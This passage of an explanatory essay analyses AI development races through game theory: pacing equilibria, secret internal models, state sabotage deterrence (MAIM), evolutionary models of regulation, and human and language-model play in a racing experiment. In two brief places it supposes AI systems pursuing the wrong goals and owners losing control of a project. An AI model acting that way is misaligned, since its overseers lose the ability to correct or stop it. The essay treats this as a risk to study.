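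Firms that remember the past can use a grim trigger, the punish-for-ever rule from the repeated prisoner's dilemma and RAND's multi-round game. The threat to race is credible when the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under this condition, permanent pacing can be the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if each firm values permanent pacing at least as highly as a joint race at every level of capability they will reach. The result covers many kinds of profit function besides the one in the example. In the example, memory does not widen the range of hazards at which the firms can pace, and the lower cutoff is still 0.5.

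Many other patterns of behaviour can be subgame-perfect, so Fudenberg and Koh also look for limits that apply to all of them. They find that if the hazard is below the lower cutoff and the firms are impatient enough, two firms that start level on the threshold will race for ever in every such equilibrium. This is because each firm can secure the value of a joint race by racing, whatever its rival does, and no other pattern gives the two firms as much in total. The firms are impatient enough if *r* plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β), which is 5 in the example, so a discount rate of 3 is too low for the result to apply.

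They also cap the probability of disaster by any given date. A firm can pause and rely partly on its rival's wish to avoid disaster, which guarantees the firm a minimum payoff. Because it will have this guarantee later, it can secure a little more at an earlier stage, and repeating the argument raises the minimum further. Every equilibrium must give each firm at least that much, which rules out paths with too high a risk of disaster. The cap applies when *r* is greater than α and *g* is above one half, so it narrowly fails to apply to the example.

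Cooperation between the firms can itself be dangerous. If they are patient, some equilibria give both of them higher profits than pacing does. For instance, with *r* at 1.2 and the hazard at 0.6, the firms can take turns developing beyond the threshold, each tolerating the other's turn because its own will come. The public bears the extra risk without sharing in the extra profit.

Economists use the same trigger strategies to explain how competitors can keep prices high without a contract, and the pacing proposal soon drew a competition lawsuit. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down. Each firm in a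 pacing equilibrium does this, since its own interest is enough to keep it there. But between the cutoffs racing is also stable, and rivals would struggle to settle on pacing, or on where the threshold lies, without talking to each other. Amodei had foreseen this difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to cover some safety conversations, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

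### When the newest models are secret

So far, each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately. Real developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, *L*. What a firm develops stays hidden from its rival for *L* units of time, and during that time it earns no money and creates no risk.

A firm that secretly switches from speed 0.5 to speed 1 gains a lead of 0.5*L* before its rival finds out. The rival then races too, but it cannot exceed speed 1, so the cheating firm keeps its lead. In the example, cheating is worth 0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4*L*), while honest pacing is worth 0.40.

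| Lag | Cheat's lead when the rival notices | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.345 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.377 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.395 |
| 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.410 |
| The rival never notices | Keeps growing | 0.417 |

Rivals keep to a safe pace only while the lag is below about 0.61. At that lag, the lead a rival gains by cheating makes its profits 36 per cent higher than in a level race, which is just enough to make up for the danger.

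The figure does not correspond to a fixed calendar time, because the length of a time unit depends on how one reads the rates. If the firms discount profits at 30 per cent a year, a unit is ten years, the hazard is 9 per cent a year and the limit is about six years. If the rates in the example are yearly, the limit is about seven months. The limit also rises steeply with the hazard, from 0.09 time units at a hazard of 0.6 to 0.35 at 0.8. Once the hazard reaches 1, cheating is unprofitable at any lag.

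Secrecy can turn the model's coordination game, a stag hunt, into a prisoner's dilemma. Which game the two firms are in depends on how soon each can see what the other is doing. If neither ever found out, a firm would get 0.417 from racing alone, 0.40 from joint pacing, 0.345 from a joint race and 0.256 from pacing alone. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Andreas Kluth compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma and then to chicken, and hopes that the United States and China will play a stag hunt instead.

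The evaluators in Amodei's plan could therefore help by reporting on a firm's internal progress. A firm that lets outsiders do this can no longer cheat unnoticed, so its rival can risk keeping to a safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh name METR, a research group that tests AI models, as a body that could do the reporting. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, public knowledge could make disaster more likely, but each team chose its safety level only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms learn about each other's moves while they can still respond.

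The lag can shrink only if both firms admit evaluators and the evaluators' findings reach the rival. An evaluator at Anthropic can reassure OpenAI but cannot tell Anthropic what OpenAI is doing. Anthropic had evaluators at work by November, according to Amodei. The White House accord also commits its signatories to outside evaluation, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method.

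Amodei likened embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Fudenberg and Koh's result partly answers this, since evaluators with no powers can support pacing if a rival will punish the cheating they uncover. But the rival punishes by racing, which exposes everyone to the disaster that pacing was meant to prevent, whereas a fine would fall only on whoever cheated.

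Musk's version of the plan would make secrecy worse. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his view that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Each company would then accumulate progress that its rivals could not see.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that models are harmless until a firm deploys them. That seems too optimistic, since the incident that alarmed Amodei happened while OpenAI was testing its agents. Without that assumption, firms are less tempted to cheat, because a secret racer would face the danger before it earned anything. In the example, a firm that understood the danger of its own unreleased models would then not benefit from cheating, whatever the lag.

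### More rivals and an uncertain threshold

Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If so, two firms are a fair approximation for now. Adding firms does not necessarily make pacing harder. If the example had two rivals, each exerting half the competitive pressure of the original one, all the figures would stay the same. But every firm at the frontier would have to take part, because a single firm that races can push the frontier past the threshold.

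A developer outside the arrangement can also limit how long it lasts. In the example, an outsider that is 0.1 behind and racing would reach the frontier after 0.2 time units. Amodei argues, in a passage discussed in Stefan Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. Bauschard objects that Amodei never explains how a small lead in models would become military domination.

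If both firms know when the outsider will arrive, any lag in punishing cheating makes pacing fail at a hazard of 0.9. Just before the arrival, neither firm can punish cheating in time, so both race. By backward induction, they then race from the start, as in a repeated game with a known last round. With no lag, the firms could keep pacing until the outsider arrived. Uncertainty about the arrival date would also help them keep pacing.

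Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety progresses at a fixed speed, whatever the firms do. Amodei thinks that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, whereas today's are a "gold mine". If he is right, progress in safety depends partly on progress in capability. Suppose that the threshold rises at 0.3 plus a fifth of the frontier's speed. It would still rise at 0.5 if the firms raced, but the fastest safe pace would be 0.375, and pacing would be worth 0.38 instead of 0.40. If the threshold rose at half the frontier's speed, with no other source of progress, the only safe speed would be zero. The firms would then race, because standing still is worth only 0.333.

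Slower development could also free people and computing power for safety work. If that raised *g* to 0.6, pacing would be worth 0.417 to each firm. But both firms would benefit from the research no matter which one funded it, so each would prefer that the other fund it.

The assumption that both firms can see the threshold is harder to defend. No instrument measures how much capability is safe, and honest evaluators could disagree about it. If Alder puts the threshold higher than Birch does, what Alder considers pacing will look like cheating to Birch. Under a grim trigger, one such misreading starts a permanent race. The Markov version tolerates small errors, only about 0.06 in the example, because firms that overshoot together pause. A common standard for measuring safety could therefore matter as much as access to each other's models. The accord leaves the companies to work out that standard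 in regular meetings.

Assuming that development is free, by contrast, makes racing look more attractive than it is. If racing cost a firm 10 per cent of its profits and pacing at half that speed cost 5 per cent, pacing together would be worth 0.38 and a joint race 0.31. A leader would do better to pace even against a rival that was sure to race, and secret cheating would no longer benefit a firm at any lag. Amodei describes another pressure towards care, in which recruits who choose Anthropic for its safety practices tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies become more interested in adopting the same practices. If such pressures cut the reward for a firm's own progress from 2 to 1.7, the upper cutoff would fall to 0.85 and racing would no longer be stable at a hazard of 0.9. Amodei's evidence for the strength of these pressures is Anthropic's own experience.

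Slowing down doesn't save a company money it has already spent. A company that has bought its chips and borrowed to build its data centres must pay for them however fast it develops AI. It also needs its revenue to keep growing, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can pause for as long as they like on their existing profits.

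## Can the threat of sabotage keep rival states in balance?

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model punish a cheat by racing, which endangers everyone. A state can also sabotage its rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could stop states from trying to dominate each other through AI. Hendrycks directs the American research organisation Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

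Under MAIM, a state that bids for dominance expects rivals to disable its project before it succeeds. Since the bid would gain it nothing, it does not bid. Sabotage could begin with covert interference in the training of a model and escalate through open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. For this to be an equilibrium, four things must hold:

- Progress is visible. Each state can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary development in time to act.
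- States know the red line, meaning the activity that would provoke sabotage.
- The threat is effective and credible. Sabotage would probably work, and a state would still want to carry it out when the moment came.
- Restraint is safe. A state that holds back can expect its rivals to leave its projects alone.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats stability as depending on whether states can see and sabotage each other's AI projects, and suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default.

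### When does a strike pay?

Suppose that a rival's success would cost a state *L*, that sabotage works with probability *s*, and that retaliation would cost *R*. If the rival's project would succeed with probability *p* when left alone, waiting costs the state *pL* on average. Striking cuts the chance of success to (1 − *s*)*p* but brings retaliation, so it costs (1 − *s*)*pL* + *R*. Striking is the better choice when

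*spL* > *R*, that is, when *p* > *R*/(*sL*).

If a state would lose 100 units from a rival's success and 30 from retaliation, and sabotage works half the time, a strike leaves it better off on average once the rival's project is more than 60 per cent likely to succeed if left alone. The table shows results under other assumptions.

| Case | Sabotage works | Loss if rival succeeds | Cost of retaliation | A strike pays above |
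|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50% | 100 | 30 | 60% |
| Deniable sabotage | 50% | 100 | 5 | 10% |
| Better-protected project | 25% | 100 | 30 | Never |
| Less harmful defeat | 50% | 50 | 30 | Never |
| Missile strike | 80% | 100 | 70 | 88% |

Protecting a project from only some kinds of sabotage can make matters worse. If a rival shuts out hackers but leaves its data centres exposed to missiles, only the last row of the table still applies. The threatened state then waits until the project is almost sure to succeed before launching missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns of this outcome, in which deterrence depends on ballistic attack alone.

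The threat of a strike may fail to deter a project's owner even when a rival would gain from carrying it out. In the starting case, a project with an 80 per cent chance of success is well above the threshold at which a strike is worth making. But sabotage works only half the time, so an owner who is certain of a strike still has a 40 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth 100 and holding back is worth 0, the owner will go ahead unless the bid would bring losses of more than 40 from wasted investment, damage and wider conflict. If sabotage worked 90 per cent of the time, losses of just over 8 would be enough to deter the owner.

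### Promises that a dominant state could break

Both states have reason to avoid the strike. In the starting case, where the project is 80 per cent likely to succeed, the threatened state expects to lose 80 if it waits and 70 if it strikes. If the rival promised to spare it a little over an eighth of the loss it would suffer from the rival's win, waiting would become the better choice. The rival would gladly offer that to protect its project.

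Nobody could make the winner keep its word. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon called this a commitment problem. A rising state cannot guarantee that it won't use its future power, so a declining state may fight now, even if both understand the situation perfectly and would prefer a bargain. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give an example in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, writing that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that a superintelligence was for peaceful purposes.

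An immediate transfer would avoid the problem if the rival could not take it back. In the example, anything worth more than 10 to the threatened state would be enough, such as computing power on its own territory. But a state with a decisive advantage could probably take that back too. MAIM instead keeps every project open to attack so that no state acquires the power it would have to promise not to use. This creates another commitment problem, because a state that leaves its data centres vulnerable has to trust its rivals not to attack them for some other reason, such as to catch up commercially.

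### Mistaking a cloud service for a bid

The calculation so far assumes that a state knows what its rival is building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes a scenario in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. A state could also miss a rival's progress, because chips and data centres do not reveal better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, built with far less computing power than observers expected, and senior American officials said they were surprised.

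Suppose a state thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is making a bid, and that a bid would succeed 80 per cent of the time. Warning signs appear in 90 per cent of bids but also in 20 per cent of harmless programmes. After seeing the signs, the state should put the chance of a bid at 82 per cent and the chance of a successful one at 65 per cent. The second figure is above the 60 per cent threshold, so the state strikes, and nearly one in five of these strikes hits a harmless programme. The rival faces a 20 per cent chance of attack even if it holds back, which makes restraint less attractive.

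False alarms also undermine the equilibrium in which nobody bids. A state that was sure its rival never bid would treat every warning sign as a false alarm and never strike. Its rival could then bid safely. In a single encounter with imperfect surveillance, every equilibrium therefore carries some risk of a bid, unless the threatening state can commit in advance to act on warning signs.

A published red line could help with that. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. They do not think the line has to be exact, and point out that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without defining "sufficiently". The comparison is imperfect, since everyone would notice the collapse of a power grid, while the change from AI assisting researchers to AI doing the research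 autonomously would happen gradually inside a company.

### From sabotage to cooperation

In MAIM, sabotage is a threat that states hope never to carry out, but in Root's first game they do carry it out. The United States and China each choose once, and sabotage is the dominant strategy for both, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Unlike in MAIM, neither state can respond to what the other does. Each sabotages regardless, which gives its rival no reason to hold back.

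Root then adds "wonder weapons", decisive military technologies that AGI might produce, and finds that they strengthen the incentive to compete. The payoffs in Alder and Birch's prisoner's dilemma can illustrate this if sabotage replaces racing. If such a weapon raised the payoff for being the only saboteur from 8 to 12, the punish-for-ever rule would sustain a truce only if the chance of another round was at least 75 per cent, up from 50.

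Repeating Root's game makes the rivalry less stable, whereas repetition made cooperation possible for Alder and Birch. Their truce relied on the victim being able to retaliate in the next round. A weapon that left the victim powerless would remove the threat of retaliation, and a lead that grew each round would weaken it.

Pre-emptive strikes make things even worse, because a state that fears an attack gains more from attacking first. Suppose that, in the starting case of the strike calculation, the threatened state also sees a 40 per cent chance that its rival is about to attack it, which would mean a loss of 50, and believes that striking first would prevent this. Its threshold for striking then falls from 60 to 20 per cent. If the rival reasons in the same way, each state has more reason to fear the other.

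The accumulating dangers in Root's last version, such as misuse, AI that pursues the wrong goals, and the spread of the technology to others, could give the two states reason to cooperate on preventing that spread. This works like the shared hazard in RAND's two-option race, except that the danger grows over time, which affects when a truce becomes stable. Suppose the danger reduced the payoff from sabotaging alone by 0.5, to 7.5, in the first round and by another 0.5 in each later round. That payoff would drop below the 6 from cooperation only in the fifth round, so states that considered only the current round would not have a stable truce until after four rounds of growing danger.

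### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, published an early critique of MAIM. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their main objection that the threat is not credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to start one. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also block the attack.

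Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage need not involve hundreds of missiles. Laboratories protect their secrets poorly, the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and a powerful state could cut off supplies of the best chips for months or years. These points make it plausible that some sabotage would succeed, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop a determined state, because stealing a project's secrets does not disable it and a shortage of chips only delays it. Each further delay would require another attack, which would again risk retaliation.

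The objection about speed is harder to answer. A project is easiest to sabotage early on, when it may never succeed, and may be able to defend itself by the time success is likely. If a rival's success would do a state 100 units of harm and retaliation would do it 30, a strike would not be worthwhile when success is 30 per cent likely and sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, or when the figures are 90 and 30 per cent. It would be worthwhile in between, for example when both are 60 per cent. How long that period lasts depends on how fast AI can improve itself. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks autonomous research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years.

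The RAND critics also argued that MAIM might not deter, because a state that halts its own programme loses as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could still steer a rival away from the riskiest methods, force it to spend money on protection, and expose its intentions if it pressed on. They doubt that a state expecting such a response would make a bid regardless of the consequences. But most of these benefits come from managing a bid that has already begun, and states could gain them even if sabotage happened repeatedly. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, where the threat of attack was not enough and attacks followed.

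Their broader defence is that states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They want to reduce the danger through agreed steps of escalation, talks about red lines and inspections. *Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests putting data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians. In the strike calculation, that would probably reduce the losses an attacker expects from retaliation, which would make the threat more credible but also make a mistaken strike more likely.

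### Making an attack pointless

Other RAND researchers seek stability by making strikes less worthwhile. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that it can get through the arrival of AGI without a disaster, whoever develops it first. They take inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

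Resilience lowers *s* for a state considering an attack on the United States. Countermeasures lower *L* for the United States if a rival succeeds, which reduces the United States' own reason to attack. Retaliation, which raises *R*, matters more to Mazarr. His similar "Resilient Equilibrium" adds formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI projects. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. MAD kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to keep that ability.

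Mueller sets out a state's general options for deterring attacks in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The state can protect its projects, threaten to retaliate, or reassure and reward a rival that leaves them alone. It must pay for protection in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever it left exposed. Protection also deters only if attacks cost the attacker something. If a deniable cyberattack costs 1 unit and has a 5 per cent chance of preventing a loss of 100, it is worth launching once the project is more than 20 per cent likely to succeed.

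How much a state would lose to a rival with AGI is therefore central, and Fearon's chapter in the same collection suggests that it would lose less than MAIM assumes. To escape nuclear retaliation, the rival would have to destroy every hidden submarine, mobile launcher and bomber at once, using a plan it could never test, or else build a near-perfect defence. Even then, its enemy could smuggle bombs into its cities. If Fearon is right, AGI would not allow one nuclear power to conquer another. If the loss were 50 instead of 100, a strike in the starting case would never be worthwhile. However, Mueller stresses that a leader who wrongly feared a decisive weapon might still attack.

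Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, spread unevenly across fields, so that states never reach a single point where they must either strike or submit. That would favour resilience over MAIM. But Mazarr also wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI industry while learning as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, each would know less about the other, and harmless programmes would be harder to recognise.

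Resilience also does little about dangers from the AI itself. Better-protected data centres make it harder for a rival to start a war over a project, but they make it just as hard for outsiders to stop a project whose owner is losing control. MAIM keeps outside intervention possible but increases the risk of conflict. Someone who fears war between states more than loss of control has reason to prefer Rideout, but the case for accepting MAIM is stronger for someone who fears loss of control more.

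### Would a faster race be safer?

Contributors to the collection disagree about whether racing itself makes conflict more likely. Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI is the most dangerous, when states know that something powerful is coming but cannot judge each other's capabilities or intentions. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, a fast and fairly open race would shorten this period, and AGI might then help governments foresee how rivals would react to their decisions.

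Miles Brundage replies that speed causes the danger. Competitors cut corners on safety, and a state that believes its rival is weeks from neutralising its nuclear weapons may feel compelled to strike on incomplete information. Military systems that react to each other automatically could also start a "flash war" before people understood what was happening. Brundage would allow threats of force only as a last resort, and only to enforce safety standards that states have defined in advance.

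Both effects could be real. If a slow race carried a 3 per cent risk of war each year for ten years, the total risk would be 26 per cent. A race that took three years at 10 per cent a year would carry almost the same risk, 27 per cent. A faster race makes war less likely only if it shortens the dangerous period by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk.

Kreps assumes that rivals can see each other's test results and how much computing power they have, but acknowledges that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it reveals these and its rival does not. States have more to lose from openness as they race harder. Kreps also thought full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long period of uncertainty that racing could shorten. Brundage instead expected computers to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.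 On that timetable, racing could remove little uncertainty, and governments would have very little time to agree on red lines or build the means to check compliance.

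## What happens when players imitate, learn or misjudge?

Most of the models so far assume that each player works out its best response. Real companies often just copy a competitor that seems to be doing well. Evolutionary game theory studies what happens when players behave like this. Biologists developed it to study animals, where an inherited behaviour becomes more common if the animals that have it leave more offspring than the others. Among companies, strategies spread through imitation instead.

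### Copying what works

Imagine a large population of developers who meet in random pairs and play Alder and Birch's coordination game. If a share *x* of the population restrains, restraint pays 6*x* + 2(1 − *x*) on average and racing pays 5*x* + 4(1 − *x*). From time to time, a developer compares its results with another's, and is likelier to switch strategy the better the other has done. The standard model of this process, called replicator dynamics, makes *x* change at the rate

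*x*(1 − *x*) × (payoff from restraint − payoff from racing) = *x*(1 − *x*)(3*x* − 2).

If 80 per cent of developers show restraint, the rate is positive and restraint spreads until everyone has adopted it. If 60 per cent do, the rate is negative and racing takes over. The dividing line is two thirds, which is also how confident Alder had to be that Birch would show restraint. But here the starting mix decides the outcome, so nobody needs to hold a belief about anyone else.

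A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, the few who try something else earn less. More exactly, it must do better against itself than a newcomer does against it or, if those payoffs are equal, do better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself. Restraint and racing both pass this test in the coordination game. In the prisoner's dilemma only racing passes. Players copy it because it earns more than restraint, but the average payoff falls from 6 to 4 as it spreads. In chicken neither passes, because each strategy earns more than the other when it is rare, and the population settles at half of each.

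Evolutionary stability is a stricter test than Nash equilibrium. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the punish-for-ever rule can be a Nash equilibrium without being evolutionarily stable. If everyone follows the rule, developers who always show restraint would earn just as much, since there is nobody to punish. Their numbers could therefore grow by chance, and racers could then exploit them.

### When does regulation help?

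*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies these ideas to AI. In its model, pairs of developers compete over a number of rounds for a large prize and earn a smaller income each round. Restraint ("SAFE") costs something and moves a developer forward at speed 1. Racing ("UNSAFE") costs nothing and moves it at a higher speed, *s*, but a developer that always races has a probability *r* of a setback that wipes out its earnings. Developers copy those who earn more, though they occasionally make mistakes or experiment.

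When the prize is close and far larger than the income along the way, the results follow from a few payoffs. If the prize is worth 1 and is averaged over the time the contest takes, two restrained developers share it and get 1/2 each. Two racers also share it, but they finish *s* times as fast and must avoid a setback, so each gets (1 − *r*)*s*/2. A racer against a restrained rival gets (1 − *r*)*s*, and the rival gets nothing.

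When *r* is above 1 − 1/*s*, developers are therefore better off if they all restrain than if they all race. To find out which strategy tends to spread, Han and colleagues compare what each earns when half the population uses it. Restraint then averages 1/4 and racing averages (1 − *r*)3*s*/4, so restraint earns more when *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). The table shows the result when racing is 1.5 times as fast as restraint.

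| Risk of a setback | Strategy that spreads | Strategy that pays more if everyone uses it | Effect of enforcing restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Racing | Racing | Developers earn less |
| 33% to 78% | Racing | Restraint | Developers earn more |
| Above 78% | Restraint | Restraint | Little change |

With five developers in each contest instead of two, the middle region extends from 33 to 94 per cent, because a larger group is more likely to include a racer who takes the whole prize.

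The claim that regulation can do harm depends on how the model counts benefits. The model averages payoffs over time, so finishing 1.5 times as fast makes the prize worth 1.5 times as much. If only the size of the prize mattered, two racers would share the same prize as two restrained developers but face greater risk, and the top row of the table would disappear. The calculation also leaves out everyone except the developers, and a public that suffered from setbacks could want restraint at much lower levels of risk. Han and colleagues tested a version in which a setback also hurts the rival, and the thresholds for a short contest stayed the same.

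In a very long contest, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and the problem can reverse, so that developers restrain themselves when they would earn more by all racing. Conditional developers in the model restrain in the first round and then copy their rival's last move. With the paper's main payoffs and no monitoring, this strategy has the advantage over racing once the risk exceeds 25 per cent, although developers would earn more by all racing until the risk reaches 50 per cent. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking. But they assume that a conditional developer faces no setbacks, even when it is copying a racer in almost every round. If it bore the same risk as that racer, both thresholds would be 50 per cent and, without monitoring, the reversal would disappear.

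### Developers with more influence

In that model, every developer is equally likely to meet and copy every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead puts developers in a network, where each competes with and copies only its neighbours. Giving every developer the same number of neighbours made almost no difference. When a few developers had many connections and most had few, racing became much rarer under the conditions where regulation had seemed necessary, though it did not disappear.

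A well-connected developer is influential because it takes part in many contests and so earns enough in total for its neighbours to copy it. Suppose that racing is 1.5 times as fast as restraint and the risk of a setback is 50 per cent. A racer with ten restrained neighbours earns 7.5 in total, but only 3.75 once they have all copied it. A restrained developer whose ten neighbours copy it earns 5. A developer at the centre of a network therefore loses earnings when its neighbours copy its racing, but gains when they copy its restraint.

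This suggests that a regulator could concentrate on a few central developers. In short contests, forcing the best-connected developers to hold back permanently sharply reduced racing among the rest. In long ones, a single such developer in a population of 1,000 was usually enough to get everyone to hold back, even where the developers would have earned more by racing.

However, the benefit largely disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of connections. The result therefore depends on a company gaining, or at least looking more successful, when it has more competitors. A large AI company may well be influential for other reasons, such as its staff moving to rivals, but the model does not include those.

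### How people played

In July, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, reported how people behaved in a similar contest. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and paired them as rival companies seeking "technological supremacy". The 340 people who finished averaged 28 years old, and more than half came from South Africa or Poland. Each earned £2 plus a bonus of up to £5.

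In every round, the players simultaneously chose either restraint, which moved a player's company forward 1.0 step, or racing, which moved it 1.5. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose restraint and 2 if both raced. If only one raced, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. The contest lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

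Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and that player then lost everything earned in the contest. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had raced, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The table gives the average payoffs for players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Stable |
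|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | Both race |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | Both restrain; both race |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | Both restrain; both race |

The payoff from racing alone is 121.6 multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. It falls below 59, the payoff from mutual restraint, when the maximum risk exceeds 51.5 per cent. Below that level of risk, mutual racing is the only equilibrium. The payoff from mutual racing is 68 multiplied by the same chance. It falls below 5.4, the payoff from restraining while the rival races, when the maximum risk exceeds 92.1 per cent. Above that level, only mutual restraint is stable. Between the two levels, both outcomes are stable, and a player needs less confidence that the rival will restrain as the risk rises. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, a player should restrain only if the rival is at least 68 per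 cent likely to do so. At 90 per cent, a 3 per cent chance is enough.

When players can vary their choices between rounds, unconditional restraint is never stable. Against someone who always restrains, a player can race once, restrain afterwards and win by half a step. Over nine rounds, that player's risk of a setback would be only 10 per cent, even in the highest-risk group. Fernández Domingos and Han find that when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, the only equilibrium among their four simple strategies is to restrain first and then copy the rival. A player who does this against a constant racer stays half a step behind and never faces a setback. Over nine rounds, that player keeps 16.6 units, while the winner can expect about 12.

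People raced in 64 per cent of their choices when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and in 56 per cent when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The results did not support either prediction that Fernández Domingos and Han had made before collecting the data: that people would race less at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task would affect how often they raced. The 10 per cent group raced significantly more than the others, but the researchers added and ran it later, and its make-up was different, with 69 per cent of its members from South Africa compared with 23 per cent in the group facing a maximum risk of 60 per cent.

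A rival's last move best predicted what a player would do next. A player with a 50 per cent chance of racing after the rival had shown restraint would have about a 70 per cent chance after the rival had raced. Position in the race mattered less than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players had shown restraint, a player with a 50 per cent chance of racing when level would have a 57 per cent chance when one step behind and a 43 per cent chance when one step ahead. That difference is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. After a round in which the player had raced, the same estimates suggest that leaders were slightly more likely than those behind to race again. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns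 need testing in a new experiment.

Players who are behind can also race for reasons other than fear. Because a loser cannot suffer a setback, a player who expects to lose can race without that risk and earn more in each round. A lagging state has a similar reason to race in Roussel and colleagues' model.

An evolutionary model built on the four strategies fits the results only loosely. If players copy success closely, the model predicts almost constant racing at 10 and 60 per cent and almost none at 90. To match what people did, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation very weak and let players pick strategies at random 5 per cent of the time. This much noise pulls the predictions towards an even mixture of strategies, so we can learn little from the match about whether people were imitating success.

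### Language models in the same contest

Researchers sometimes use language models as inexpensive substitutes for human volunteers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) reports how seven models played the same game against copies of themselves. Both researchers from the human experiment worked on it. The table shows how often each population raced in the first five rounds. The last column shows how much a statistical model relied on the rival's previous move when predicting the next choice.

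| Player | Rounds spent racing | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Unclear |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, raced about as often as the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano raced almost exactly as often as people did but responded far less to its rival, so players can race equally often and still behave differently. Each model's play also varied less than people's. When Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns, people's games covered all eleven and Claude Opus 5's covered only two.

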